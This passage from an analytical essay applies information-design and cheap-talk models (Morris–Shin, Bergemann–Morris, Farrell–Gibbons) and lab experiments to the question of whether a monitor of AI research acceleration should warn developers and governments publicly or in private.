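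In the earlier example the outcome depended entirely on publicity, but here publicity changes it by only five points, mainly because the developers now know the monitor's rule. A developer that receives a private message to slow can calculate a probability of about 88% that the other received one too, whereas in the earlier example it could only guess 0.6. Slowing alone is also less harmful in this game, since it still gives a payoff of 0.4 when acceleration is real. A monitor that publishes its rules for warning people, and has a record of following them, can therefore get much of the benefit of an announcement while keeping each warning private. No monitor of AI acceleration yet has such a record. The developers' own data would limit the benefit further, because a monitor has less influence on recipients that are already well informed.

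The calculation also assumes that the recipients settle on whichever equilibrium the monitor prefers. Without that assumption, private messages can work better than public ones. Under the public rule above, a developer told to slow puts the chance that acceleration is real at 4/7. If it expects the other to ignore the message, slowing is worth −0.2, so both ignoring it is also an equilibrium. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva study a sender who has to plan for the worst equilibrium. A public message is then sure to work only if each developer would slow alone, which limits f to 0.4. Private messages can raise that limit by leaving each developer unsure of its place in a sequence. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024) require each recipient to be willing to act even if only those ahead of it in the sequence will. A developer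 that thinks it is equally likely to be first or second will slow as long as f is below 5/9, or about 0.56. In the best scheme, the developers receive different messages but still always act together. A real monitor could hardly control beliefs that finely, but it may be able to release information more than once. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that a sender who can release information over time can make the outcome it prefers the only equilibrium.

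### When recipients lean too heavily on an announcement

An error in a public announcement reaches everyone who hears it. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that recipients can rationally give a public estimate more weight than its accuracy deserves. In their model, each recipient wants to match its action to the true state of the world and also to stay close to what everyone else does. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, is the weight on staying close to the others. Each recipient has a private estimate of the truth, and all see the same public estimate.

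Suppose a monitor announces that AI research is going twice as fast as before, while a government's own analysts put the speed-up at 1.4. If the two estimates are equally precise, the government's best guess is 1.7. Other governments have also seen the announcement, but the government doesn't know their private estimates, so it expects their average guess to be 1.85. It expects them, in turn, to put one another's average guess at 1.925. Each further layer of guessing moves closer to the announced figure. If r, the weight the government puts on matching other governments' actions, is 3/4, it acts as if the speed-up were 1.88.

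In general, let α be the precision of the public estimate and β that of each private one, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. A recipient that cared only about the truth would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium the weight is α/(α + (1 − r)β), which is 80% in the example instead of 50%. If the announcement is wrong, everyone is wrong in the same direction, and the private estimates that could have corrected it count for little. Recipients also have less reason to acquire good estimates of their own.

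Morris and Shin give two examples from official statistics. Some commentators blamed flawed British earnings data for needlessly tight credit in spring and summer 1998. Australia began publishing its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because noise in the monthly figures was unsettling financial markets. A monitor that publishes a monthly measure of AI acceleration would also have to choose between early figures and reliable ones.

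Morris and Shin advised official bodies not to publish more to well-informed recipients unless the information was very precise. In a comment on their paper, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) replied that publication is usually beneficial in their model. Making the public estimate more precise does harm only if recipients put more than half their weight on matching one another's actions (r above 1/2) and the public estimate is less than one eighth as precise as a recipient's private one. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, because it spends far more on data than any private trader.

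A monitor deciding whether to publish at all, however, faces a higher threshold than one eighth. Svensson also calculated that an announcement is better than silence only if it is at least 2r − 1 times as precise as the private estimates. If r is 3/4, it must be at least half as precise. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, but pointed out that this threshold can be high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, it is 90%.

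Svensson's reason for confidence in central banks applies only partly to monitors of AI acceleration. A developer knows its own research better than any outside evaluator does, but an evaluator that has seen inside several companies may estimate the state of the whole industry about as precisely as any one developer can. Governments of countries without a frontier developer have almost no private estimate. Morris and Shin found that a more precise announcement always helps recipients who have no private estimate at all.

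Their result also assumes that acting alike has no value to society in itself. In the model, staying close to the others is a zero-sum contest, and society benefits only when actions match the truth. This describes fairly well how investors guess one another's reaction to news about AI, or how developers hurry only because others do. It fits a joint slowdown less well, because there acting together is itself the benefit. Svensson notes that later models, in which coordination is useful to society, find that better public information raises welfare. The warning about overreaction therefore applies mainly to share prices and races, and much less to a joint slowdown.

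Morris, Shin and Tong added a complication that matters for AI, where many people read the same benchmarks. In their example, every recipient's private estimate contains part of a shared error. The official body has two sources, only one of which contains that error, and combining them gives it a more accurate estimate. But if the shared error weighs twice as heavily in the official source as in the private estimates, publishing the combined estimate leaves recipients further from the truth. Their average squared error is 0.39, compared with 0.35 when the body ignores the source containing the shared error. Svensson replied that combining the sources is better if the shared error weighs the same in the official source and the private estimates.

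Other developers and governments can also consult the Epoch AI index that METR used, so their private estimates probably already share any bias in it. Outsiders may therefore learn more from METR's interviews and its access to internal models than from another reading of the index, even if that evidence is less exact.

### Telling only some of the recipients

If a noisy announcement can make recipients overreact, a monitor could limit its audience rather than blur or withhold it. Cornand and Heinemann (2008) recommend this in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*. In their version of the Morris–Shin model, the sender chooses how precise its message is and what share of the recipients get it. They conclude that the message should always be as precise as possible but should sometimes go to only some of the recipients. Those recipients can make better decisions, and they rely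 on the message less because they know that others lack it.

The best share of recipients to tell is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if that exceeds 1. A sender should tell everyone if r is 1/3 or less, or if its message is at least twice as precise as the private estimates. The table gives the average squared error of recipients' actions when r is 3/4, the value at which Svensson's one-eighth limit applies, scaled so that the error is 1 when the sender stays silent.

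| Precision of the message relative to private estimates | Error if everyone is told | Best share to tell | Error at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 1.33 | 50% | 0.96 |
| One half | 1.00 | 67% | 0.83 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 89% | 0.67 |
| Twice | 0.41 | 100% | 0.41 |

Limiting the audience makes a large difference only when the message is imprecise, and even then most of the benefit comes from avoiding the harm of telling everyone. When the message is one eighth as precise as the recipients' private estimates, telling half of them is only slightly better than telling none. Once the message is as precise as those estimates, it hardly matters whether the sender tells 89% of the recipients or all of them.

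In an article for general readers, *Can central banks talk too much*, Cornand and Heinemann suggest ways to keep a message from becoming common knowledge. A central bank can put it in a speech, give it to a few newspapers, release it at irregular times or talk to a small number of private banks. They say common knowledge is harder to achieve than to avoid, since even people who read the same newspaper read it at different times. A monitor that wants full publicity should do the opposite and announce the time of release beforehand. They also concede that an independent central bank in a democracy is accountable to the public, and so can't keep its most important information from part of the population.

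Partial publicity has another drawback for a monitor that wants developers to slow together. In Cornand and Heinemann's model, nobody outside the contest gains when recipients act alike, so the sender loses nothing by making each recipient less sure that the others have the information. But the announcement to the two developers at the start helped only because it made each sure that the other had the evidence. If the monitor instead sent its evidence to each developer with a probability of 0.6 and told neither whom it had chosen, a developer that received it would again put the chance that the other had it at 0.6, and would not slow down.

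## When do separate briefings work better?

Developers can slow down together only if each knows that the other has heard the warning, but in other situations that knowledge does harm. A developer that learns its main competitor is about to slow down may see a chance to take the lead, and a public announcement lets it know exactly when that chance has come.

### When a competitor's restraint is an opportunity

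This example changes one payoff in the earlier game, where the monitor wants two developers to slow even in doubtful cases. Slowing alone is still worth 0.4 if acceleration is real and −1 if it is not, but the bonus of 0.2 for slowing together becomes a penalty of 0.2. The penalty could represent the customers a developer passes up by slowing just when its competitor has stopped serving them. The two decisions are now strategic substitutes.

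Suppose acceleration is real in 100 cases and not in another 100, and the monitor tells both developers to slow in all the real ones. Each developer gains 0.2 per real case, or 20 in total, so it will follow the warnings as long as its losses from false alarms total no more than 20. It loses 1.2 from a false alarm if the other developer slows too, and 1 if the other doesn't. If the warnings are public, both developers respond to the same false alarms, and each accepts at most 20/1.2, or about 17. If the warnings are private, the monitor can send each false alarm to only one developer, and each accepts up to 20 false alarms.

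In the earlier notation, the obedience condition is f ≤ 0.2 − 0.2b, so the monitor does best when b, the chance of a false alarm to both, is zero. Bergemann and Morris derive this rule for their investment game. If the monitor draws each developer's message separately, it can still raise f to about 0.19.

The private scheme depends on neither developer seeing the other's message. A developer told to slow down puts the chance that acceleration is real at five in six. If it could see that its competitor had not been told to slow down, it would know its own message was a false alarm, because the monitor warns both developers whenever acceleration is real.

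The gain is only three points and may not exist outside the theory. In the laboratory, Ziegler found that when people's actions were strategic substitutes, public messages persuaded them as well as private ones did.

Private messages have a larger advantage when the monitor needs only one recipient to act. *Static Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) also considers this case. Suppose the monitor wants at least one of two governments to audit the developers, because either audit would produce the data it needs. A government that audits gains 0.4 if acceleration is real and loses 1 if it is not, whatever the other government does. Each government will then accept false alarms in 40 of the 100 cases where acceleration is not real. Public false alarms reach both governments in the same 40 cases. Private ones can go to one government in 40 cases and to the other in a different 40,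 so at least one audits in 80. If the gain from a justified audit were 0.5, at least one government would always audit, although neither would do so without a message.

A monitor that never raises false alarms can sometimes gain from selective briefing too. Suppose two allied governments could each build a tool for verifying a treaty. A tool costs 1 to build and is worth 3 to each of them, and a second one adds nothing. If both know that the danger is real but cannot confer, each may reason that the other will probably build. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each builds with probability 2/3, so they end up with two tools four times out of nine and none one time out of nine. If the monitor briefs only one government, and the other has no idea that anything is wrong, the briefed government knows that it has to build the tool itself, so exactly one tool is always built. Smolin and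 Yamashita (2022) found a similar pattern in an investment game, where it is optimal to inform one investor fully and tell the others nothing.

But the monitor could achieve the same division of labour in public by naming the government that should build the tool. The other government would then also know about the danger and could prepare its hospitals and power grid.

### Recipients with different thresholds

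Many recipients of evidence of AI acceleration can decide without watching one another, as a government can when it protects its own power grid. Arieli and Babichenko (2019) studied this situation in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, using a model in which a sender tries to persuade a group to adopt a product. The sender can send each member a private signal, and no member's choice affects the others' payoffs.

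Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that acceleration is real. Government A will act if it puts the chance at 0.4 or more, and government B will act only at 0.75 or more. The monitor wants as many governments as possible to act. The table shows what the monitor can achieve in 100 cases, with acceleration real in 30 of them.

| Monitor's rule | Cases where A acts | Cases where B acts | Total | Total when acceleration is not real |
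|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveal the truth | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Best public scheme | 40 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Best private scheme | 75 | 40 | 115 | 55 |

Under the private scheme, the monitor warns A in all 30 real cases and in 45 of the others. When A gets a warning, the chance that acceleration is real is 30/75, or 0.4, which is just enough for A to act. The monitor warns B in the 30 real cases and in only 10 others, so the chance is 30/40, or 0.75. A public warning has to mean the same thing to both governments. If the monitor makes its warnings strong enough for B to act, both governments act in 40 cases, for 80 actions in all. If it issues weaker warnings, A acts in 75 cases and B never does.

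Private messages work better here because they let the monitor exaggerate more to the government that is easier to convince. If both governments had a threshold of 0.4, a public warning would persuade both to act in 75 cases, and private messages could do no better. Private messages would also not help if the monitor needed both governments to act together, for example in a joint inspection, because B will never act in more than 40 cases.

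With more recipients, the gap can become very large. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) showed that the best private scheme can outperform the best public one by a factor that grows with the size of the problem. It also showed that drawing each recipient's message separately achieves at least 63% of what the best private scheme does, provided there are only two possible states and each further recipient who acts adds no more to the sender's goal than the one before.

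Senders nevertheless often choose public messages. Xu (2019), in *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities*, gives three reasons. Reaching many people one by one may cost too much, recipients may share what they hear, and giving people different information may be unfair. The number of recipients is hardly an obstacle for a monitor of AI acceleration, which may have a few dozen governments and developers to brief, but the other two reasons apply fully.

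The scheme can fail even if the recipients never talk to each other. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, note that private persuasion becomes "semi-private" when recipients can see what the others are doing. Government B acts in every real case, so if A sees that B has done nothing, it can conclude that acceleration is not real and will ignore its own warning. Emergency laws and new inspection powers appear in the newspapers, so the monitor could keep A's extra 35 actions only if A had to decide before it could see what B did.

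### Who pays for the extra action

In this example, telling the full truth already makes both governments act in all 30 cases where acceleration is real. Any additional actions the monitor gains through persuasion must therefore come from the 70 cases where it is not real.

The monitor gets both governments to act more often, but leaves them no better off than if they had ignored it. A's threshold of 0.4 means that it gains 3 when it acts on a real warning and loses 2 when it acts on a false one. Over the 100 cases, A gains 90 from the real warnings and loses 90 on the 45 false ones. If the monitor had always told it the truth, A would have gained 90. B gains 1 when it acts on a real warning and loses 3 when it acts on a false one, so it gains 30 from its 30 real warnings and loses 30 on its 10 false ones.

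A monitor bound to the truth therefore gains nothing here by persuading governments in private. It needs another reason to brief them confidentially, such as the risk that competitors will learn from a public report how to speed up their own research. If a government receives a confidential warning and the monitor's only reason for secrecy is that the warning works better in private, the government should ask how it compares with the warnings others received.

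### When recipients do too little for everyone else

This conclusion treats needless action as pure waste. But a slowdown could benefit people other than the developer that slows, in which case a developer that considers only its own interest will slow too seldom. In their 2016 slides, Bergemann and Morris consider a benevolent government that advises firms. If it advised a single firm and wanted what the firm wants, it would always tell the firm everything. With two firms whose investments benefit each other, it might manipulate their information for their own good.

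Suppose each developer again gets 0.4 from slowing if acceleration is real and −1 if it is not, and that its slowing also gives the other developer a benefit z, because the danger to both falls. A developer that responds to a false alarm loses 1, and the other gains z. If z is 0.5, each false alarm leaves the two worse off by 0.5 in total, so a benevolent monitor would tell the truth. If z is 1.5, each false alarm leaves them better off by 0.5 in total, so the monitor would raise as many as the obedience condition allows, which is 40 in every 100 cases where acceleration is not real.

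The extra action still comes entirely from false alarms, but now it is worth having. However, z can exceed 1 only if slowing is a good idea even when AI is not speeding up research, and the monitor could then argue openly for slowing. A binding rule or an agreement between the two developers could bring about a slowdown in all 100 cases without anyone having to believe anything false.

The conclusion is weaker when acceleration comes in degrees. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 50 have no acceleration, 30 have moderate acceleration and 20 have severe acceleration. Developer A gains 1 by slowing in a severe case and loses 0.5 by slowing in a moderate one, although the rest of the world would be better off if it slowed in both. If the monitor always tells A the exact finding, A slows only in the 20 severe cases. If the monitor reports only that acceleration is "moderate or severe", A expects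 to gain 20 and lose 15 by slowing in all 50 of those cases, so it does. The monitor gets A to slow in the 30 moderate cases as well, without reporting anything false.

A vague public report does this as well as a vague private one, unless another developer needs the exact finding. Suppose developer B gains 0.5 by slowing in a severe case and loses 1 by slowing in a moderate one. B ignores the vague report but slows in the 20 severe cases if it gets the exact finding. The monitor gets 40 slowdowns if both developers receive the exact finding, 50 if both receive the vague report, and 70 if A receives the vague report and B the exact finding. The best public rule that never reports acceleration where there is none gets 60.

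So a truthful monitor can have a persuasive reason for confidentiality if recipients care too little about others and differ in how much evidence they need. This reason is uncomfortable because the scheme depends on A not knowing something that B knows and that would change A's decision. The scheme also needs a fixed rule about how much detail each developer gets. Otherwise, A may take a vague report as a sign that acceleration is only moderate, and carry on.

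Exaggeration is a greater danger when the developers themselves supply the evidence, since each wants the others to slow down more than it wants to slow down itself. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, studied a similar incentive in a laboratory game. Three players each see an imperfect signal of how much a shared project will return, then send one another free messages before deciding what to contribute. The group does best if everyone is truthful, but each player has a reason to exaggerate the return so that the others contribute more. Developers who warned one another about acceleration through a private channel would have the same reason to exaggerate.

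### A developer with two audiences

All these schemes need a monitor that follows its rule. A sender who deals with the same recipients for years has credibility to protect, as Dughmi and Xu note, but a developer that is about to sell shares to the public has much less reason to follow a rule. Its statements may be what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the developer can make them freely, the audience cannot check them, and nothing binds the developer to them.

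Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when two audiences can believe such a sender. Their model fits the case where AI is speeding up a developer's research by either a lot or a little. Investors will buy the developer's shares if they think the speed-up is large, and regulators will impose controls if they think the same. The table shows what the developer gains when each audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

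| Audience | Speed-up is large | Speed-up is small |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +3 | −2 |
| Regulators | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 |

In private, the developer will tell investors that the speed-up is large and regulators that it is small, whatever the truth. Investors and regulators who understand this will ignore these claims, so neither group learns anything. In public, the developer has to make the same claim to both. If it exaggerates a small speed-up, it gains 2 from investors but loses 3 from the resulting controls. If it plays down a large one, it gains 2 by avoiding controls but loses 3 from investors. Telling the truth is best in either case, so both audiences can believe the announcement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and they suggest it may explain why a firm can be believed when it speaks to a credit-rating agency and a trade union at once.

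Mutual discipline depends on the size of the stakes. Suppose a share sale is near, and exaggerating a small speed-up would gain the developer 4 from investors instead of 2, while losing it 3 with regulators. The developer would then announce a large speed-up whether the real one was large or small, so nobody would learn anything from the announcement.

A confidential briefing can be the more truthful channel when the developer has good reason to be honest with regulators. If its research is speeding up a lot, it may want the state's help in protecting its models from foreign spies, and if not, it may want to avoid controls. Suppose honesty with regulators is worth 2 to it in the first case and 3 in the second, so it tells them the truth in private. Its honesty in public also depends on what it can gain from investors. If exaggerating a small speed-up gains it 2 from them, it will still be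 honest, and investors can trust the announcement because regulators are listening. If exaggerating gains it 4, it will exaggerate, so neither audience can rely on a public announcement, and regulators can learn the truth only in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. Their examples are a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if the candidate will read it, and a summit between heads of state, which could turn into posturing if everything were public.

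A developer might reasonably brief a regulator in confidence shortly before a share sale and announce its evidence publicly at other times. A regulator that wants a public statement it can rely on should ask for one when the developer has little to sell.

A sender who would be honest with each audience in private will also be honest with both in public, because the gains from honesty add up. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, note that this can fail when the sender can prove what it says. A developer that hands over experiment logs instead of making claims may therefore be willing to inform a regulator and an investor separately, but not together.

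A developer that would be believed in public may still choose to say nothing. Suppose investors would buy and regulators would stay out if they heard no news. The developer in the table would then get a payoff of 3 from silence, whether the speed-up is large or small, and 1 from an honest announcement. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who keeps quiet about the choice so that neither leaves. By this reasoning, the developers whose announcements would be most informative may be among the least willing to make them, and a government that wants such announcements may have to require them.

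The two authors left open what a listener should infer when a speaker says something in private that they could have said in public, and a regulator in a confidential briefing has good reason to ask that question.

In a mild case from August, Anthropic's public statement about its speed-up was consistent with the private version of its risk report but more reassuring. The difference became public because METR had read both versions and could write about them. An evaluator with that access can provide some of the accountability of a public statement, even when much of the evidence stays private. The confidential summaries that large developers send to California have no such reader, so nobody can compare them with what the companies tell investors.

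### Combining public and private messages

Farrell and Gibbons allow the sender to reveal only everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov let it reveal part of what it knows. In their model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each recipient chooses how strongly to respond. The monitor wants each response to match the truth. A recipient may want to respond more strongly or more weakly than that by a fixed amount, called its bias.

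The monitor can tell each recipient as much in private as it could if the other did not exist, but in public it has to speak as if to a single recipient with the average of their two biases. A recipient whose bias is 1/4 or more in either direction can't believe anything useful the monitor says, because the monitor is too tempted to misreport to correct for the bias.

Suppose one government would respond too strongly by 1/2 and another too weakly by 1/2. In private, the monitor would play down the evidence to the first and exaggerate it to the second, so neither could believe the monitor. In public, the two biases cancel, and the monitor can credibly report the exact value. If instead one government has no bias and the other would respond too strongly by 1/2, the average bias is 1/4 and a public message conveys nothing, but the monitor can still tell the unbiased government everything in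 private. In general, a public message is better when recipients disagree with the monitor in opposite directions, and private messages are at least as good when the recipients' average bias is large.

Two-track disclosure can do better than either track alone. Suppose the first government is unbiased and the second would overreact by 1/4. The monitor's loss is the average squared distance between each government's response and the truth, summed over both governments.

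| What the monitor does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.229 |
| Private messages only | 0.146 |
| Public message only | 0.135 |
| Public message, then a private one in some cases | 0.129 |

In the combined scheme, the monitor announces whether the truth is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the monitor also privately gives the unbiased government the exact figure. If it is below, the monitor tells that government nothing more, even though the two want the same response.

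Withholding the exact figure from the unbiased government makes the announcement credible. The monitor is tempted to announce "below" when the truth is slightly above, to calm the government that responds too strongly. If the unbiased government always received the exact figure, a misleading announcement wouldn't harm it, so the monitor would make one, and the other government would stop believing reassuring announcements. But when the unbiased government has only the announcement to go on, false reassurance would make it respond much too weakly, which the monitor wants to avoid.

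The combined scheme improves on a public message alone by only about 4% here. However, Goltsman and Pavlov prove that a combined scheme beats the best public message whenever one recipient is close enough to the monitor's view and the other's bias, in either direction, is above zero but below 1/2. A state institute with a like-minded government and a more excitable ally would often be in that position. The arrangement would be awkward, though, because the ally would believe the institute's reassurances only if the institute's own ministers had to rely on the same reassurances as everyone else.

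## Do people respond to public and private messages as the theory predicts?

All these schemes rely on recipients to work out how far to trust a message and what others have probably heard. Ziegler ran two preregistered experiments with students in Amsterdam and Munich to test whether people can do this.

### Two workers and a manager

Ziegler used Bergemann and Morris's investment game, but told participants that they were workers deciding whether to work on a project. Working corresponds to slowing down. The project was worth working on half the time. In the first experiment, a computer played the manager, who knew whether the project was worth working on and advised each worker. Each point in the table was worth five cents.

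| Your earnings | Complements, good project | Complements, bad project | Substitutes, good project | Substitutes, bad project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 210 | 100 | 210 | 20 |
| Only you work | 180 | 70 | 260 | 70 |
| You don't work | 170 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

Without advice, working loses money on average in both games. When the project was good, the manager always advised both workers to work. When it was bad, the manager sometimes still advised working, to both workers at once under the public rule and to only one of them under the private rule. Participants saw the rule before they played.

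Ziegler tested three rates of false alarms. At the lowest rate, workers who followed the advice gained at least 22 points on average. At the middle rate they gained less than five, so the advice only just met the obedience condition, and at the highest they lost more than five. In the complements game, the middle rate was 48 false alarms per 100 bad projects when they were public, but only 34 per worker when they were private, because a worker who follows a false alarm alone loses 100 points instead of 70. In the substitutes game, the middle rate was lower for public false alarms (23) than for private ones (34).

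The experiment ran online in March 2021 with 432 people. Each person played only one of the two games, with one kind of message, for 60 rounds (20 at each level). Partners changed at random every round within a group of six.

People followed 90% of the advice at the lowest level, 78% at the middle level and 66% at the highest, where theory predicted that they would follow only some of it. These figures include advice not to work, which is easier to follow. The obedience condition is therefore a fair guide to behaviour, but people lost confidence gradually and did not stop following advice at a sharp threshold.

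A monitor tempted to exaggerate should expect to gain less than theory predicts. In theory, going from the lowest to the middle level would raise the share of workers who worked by 8 points in the substitutes game and 12 in the complements game. The share hardly moved under substitutes and fell by about 4 points under complements, because people received more advice to work but were less willing to follow it. Caution is probably part of the reason. When Ziegler offered participants a lottery with the same odds and no partner, 86% accepted the version matching the lowest level and fewer than half accepted the one matching the middle level. The 75 false alarms per 100 in the earlier calculation for two developers are therefore a ceiling, and a real monitor should expect to fall well short of it.

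The results went in the predicted direction in one game but not in the other. Under complements, public messages raised the share who worked by 9 percentage points, rather than the predicted 3. Under substitutes, theory predicted a 4-point advantage for private messages, but public and private messages did equally well. Across both games, Ziegler estimates the unexplained advantage of public messages at about 3 points, though the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.08). At the middle level, where the test was strongest, the estimate is 6 points (p = 0.02).

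The experiment also eases the worry that both recipients will ignore a message in games of complements. At the middle level, only 4% of groups came close to that outcome.

### Why private messages did worse

Ziegler looked for the causes after seeing the data, so the explanations are less certain than the main results. Participants accepted the lottery equally often whether its odds matched those of public or private messages, so the difference must come from having to deal with another person.

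One cause is that private messages are harder to reason about. A worker with a public message knows what the partner has heard, whereas a worker with a private one has to consider several possibilities. Participants with public messages made about 1.2 fewer mistakes in the comprehension quizzes than the comparison group, which averaged 6.7. Behaviour after private messages was also more erratic, and workers had reason to trust advice less when they could not predict what their partner would do. In the steadier half of the groups, private messages did better under substitutes, as predicted, by about 5 points, but in the more erratic half, public messages did better by about 3 points.

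The other cause is a loss of trust. Ziegler compared people who received a false alarm in the first round under a new rule with people who did not. With private messages, those who had received one followed the manager's advice 13 percentage points less often in the remaining rounds. With public messages there was almost no drop. The size of the loss can't explain this, at least under substitutes, where a worker lost 150 points from a shared false alarm and only 100 from a solitary one. Participants seem to have resented being the only one misled, but this is only a plausible reading, because Ziegler also measured how much each participant disliked unequal payoffs, and that did not explain the advantage of public messages. By Ziegler's rough calculation, the difficulty of private messages accounts for about 61% of their disadvantage and the loss of trust for the rest.

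A monitor would risk the same reaction if it privately warned one developer, but not its competitor, of an acceleration that turned out not to be real.

### When people play the monitor

In the second experiment, run in August and September 2022, people took over the manager's role. Ziegler recruited another 360 participants and put them in groups of three managers and six workers. A manager earned 90 points a round plus 100 for every worker who worked, whatever the project was like, and the workers knew this. Each round the manager chose one of the six rules (public or private, at three levels), and the workers saw which one.

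Managers chose public messages in 55% of rounds, and about 22 percentage points more often under complements than under substitutes. They understood the theory's main idea without being taught it, and their choices were close to optimal given what workers believed.

Managers were worse at judging how far to exaggerate. They typically chose the middle level but often chose the highest, especially under substitutes, and would have got more work done with fewer false alarms. They expected following to be only 6 points lower at the highest level than at the lowest, while workers expected it to be 17 points lower.

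In most experiments on cheap talk, senders are more honest than their interests require. Ziegler suggests that choosing a disclosure rule may feel less like lying than making a false statement does, since chance decides who gets misled and when. If that is right, a committee that sets a monitor's disclosure policy could be more willing to exaggerate than an official who briefs a minister in person. That possibility is a reason to have someone outside the monitor review the policy.

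### Acting together without a persuader

Publicity makes a difference of only a few points in these experiments, where everybody knows the sender's rule. It makes a much larger difference when people have to guess what their partner knows. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) studied this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* with a game about a butcher and a baker. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high enough.

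What varied was how the players learned the price:

- A messenger told one player, who had no idea what the partner knew.
- One player knew the price and knew that the partner knew it too.
- One player knew all this, and also knew that the partner was aware of it.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports on a study of common knowledge and cooperation that ran four experiments with 1,033 people. The study's lead author, Kyle Thomas, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of players tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge.

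A 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues found the same ordering but a much smaller effect. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the rates as 39% with private knowledge, 43% and 55% with the two kinds of shared knowledge, and 70% with common knowledge. The replication excluded 345 people and kept 247, so its exact figures also call for some caution. Still, its gap of 31 points between private and common knowledge is probably a safer guide than the original study's gap of 70.

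The figures for common knowledge, 85% and 70%, exceed the 2/3 threshold from the earlier example of two developers, 70% only barely. The figures for shared knowledge, 50% and 55%, fall below it. If developers behaved like these players, slowing would be worthwhile after an announcement but not after a pair of briefings, even if each developer knew that the other had been briefed.

Shared knowledge also leaves many people acting alone. If partners choose independently and each acts half the time, one acts without the other in half of all pairs. This falls to about a quarter of pairs if each acts 85% of the time, but it is 42% at the replication's rate of 70%, so a loudspeaker announcement alone does not guarantee that partners act together.

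### The coffee problem

In the electronic mail game, perfectly rational developers never slow down, however many confirmations they exchange. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested 802 people on a problem with the same logic. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet for coffee in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. Going to different places is by far the worst result.

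Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because their colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't safely go either, because their colleague may arrive at 8:50 and stay away. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, so the only safe plan is never to go to the canteen.

Almost nobody reasoned this way. About 90% of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. Pairs met in the canteen more than 80% of the time when both players arrived before 8:50, but nearly half of pairs ended up in different places when one player arrived at 8:50. The 680 players recruited online began with $10 each and would have kept $9.80 if both players in each pair had always gone to their offices, but they kept $2.36 on average. They did not learn to avoid the problem in later rounds, and fewer than 4% of all participants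 agreed afterwards that there was no safe time for coffee.

The players were more sensible than their low earnings suggest. If nine out of ten colleagues go to the canteen at 8:40, it makes sense to go there at 8:30, and a player who stayed away on principle would usually have earned less. The losses came mainly from the boundary, where half the players went one way and half the other.

The results of Bolander and colleagues suggest that most recipients would treat two or three layers of confirmation as good enough and act. If they were less sure of one another, some would slow down alone. This changes the risk for a monitor from no one acting to some recipients acting alone.

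People understand that seeing something in public is different from seeing it privately. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. They asked whether one guard would be justified in holding a belief about the other with 18 layers of "she knows that I know". When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed. When each had seen it from a hidden position, 17.5% still agreed, although the guards had no reason to hold such a belief. Participants were judging fictional characters and had nothing at stake, so the study is evidence of what people understand, but not of how they act.

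### Overreaction and honesty

Cornand and Heinemann, who proposed giving an imprecise message to only part of the audience, published a laboratory study in 2014. According to Ziegler's summary, participants gave a public signal more weight than a private one when they had stronger reasons to coordinate. The proposal relies on this tendency, but the study didn't test what happens when a sender tells only some of the recipients.

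Other experiments suggest that the danger of overreaction is smaller than in Morris and Shin's model. Ziegler cites work by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, and by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, on games in which players receive imperfect signals about the state of the world and gain from acting alike. Players' behaviour differed less between public and private signals than theory predicts. If the same is true of governments, a monitor has less to gain from limiting the audience for a noisy estimate.

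Ziegler also mentions two experiments on Farrell and Gibbons's problem of a sender with two audiences, one by Battaglini and Makarov and one by Drugov and colleagues. In both, senders were more truthful in public than in private. These results support the idea that regulators and investors can keep a developer honest by listening to the same statement.

### From students to governments and AI companies

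Ziegler's audience of two is a fair model of a race between two leading developers, but it is too small to represent the few dozen governments that might want a briefing. Ziegler describes larger audiences as an open question.

Expertise probably makes private messages work better. A government can have analysts work out what a warning implies, which should make its response less erratic, and private messages did show their predicted advantage in Ziegler's steadier groups. But being good with evidence does not make people good at reasoning about what others know. Bolander and colleagues tested 80 students on a course in artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems who had already studied social cognition. The students lost $0.83 of imaginary money per round, about half as much as the online players, but still did not find the safe plan. De Freitas and colleagues admit in a footnote that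 two of the three researchers made the error they were studying when they designed the experiment, until the third noticed.

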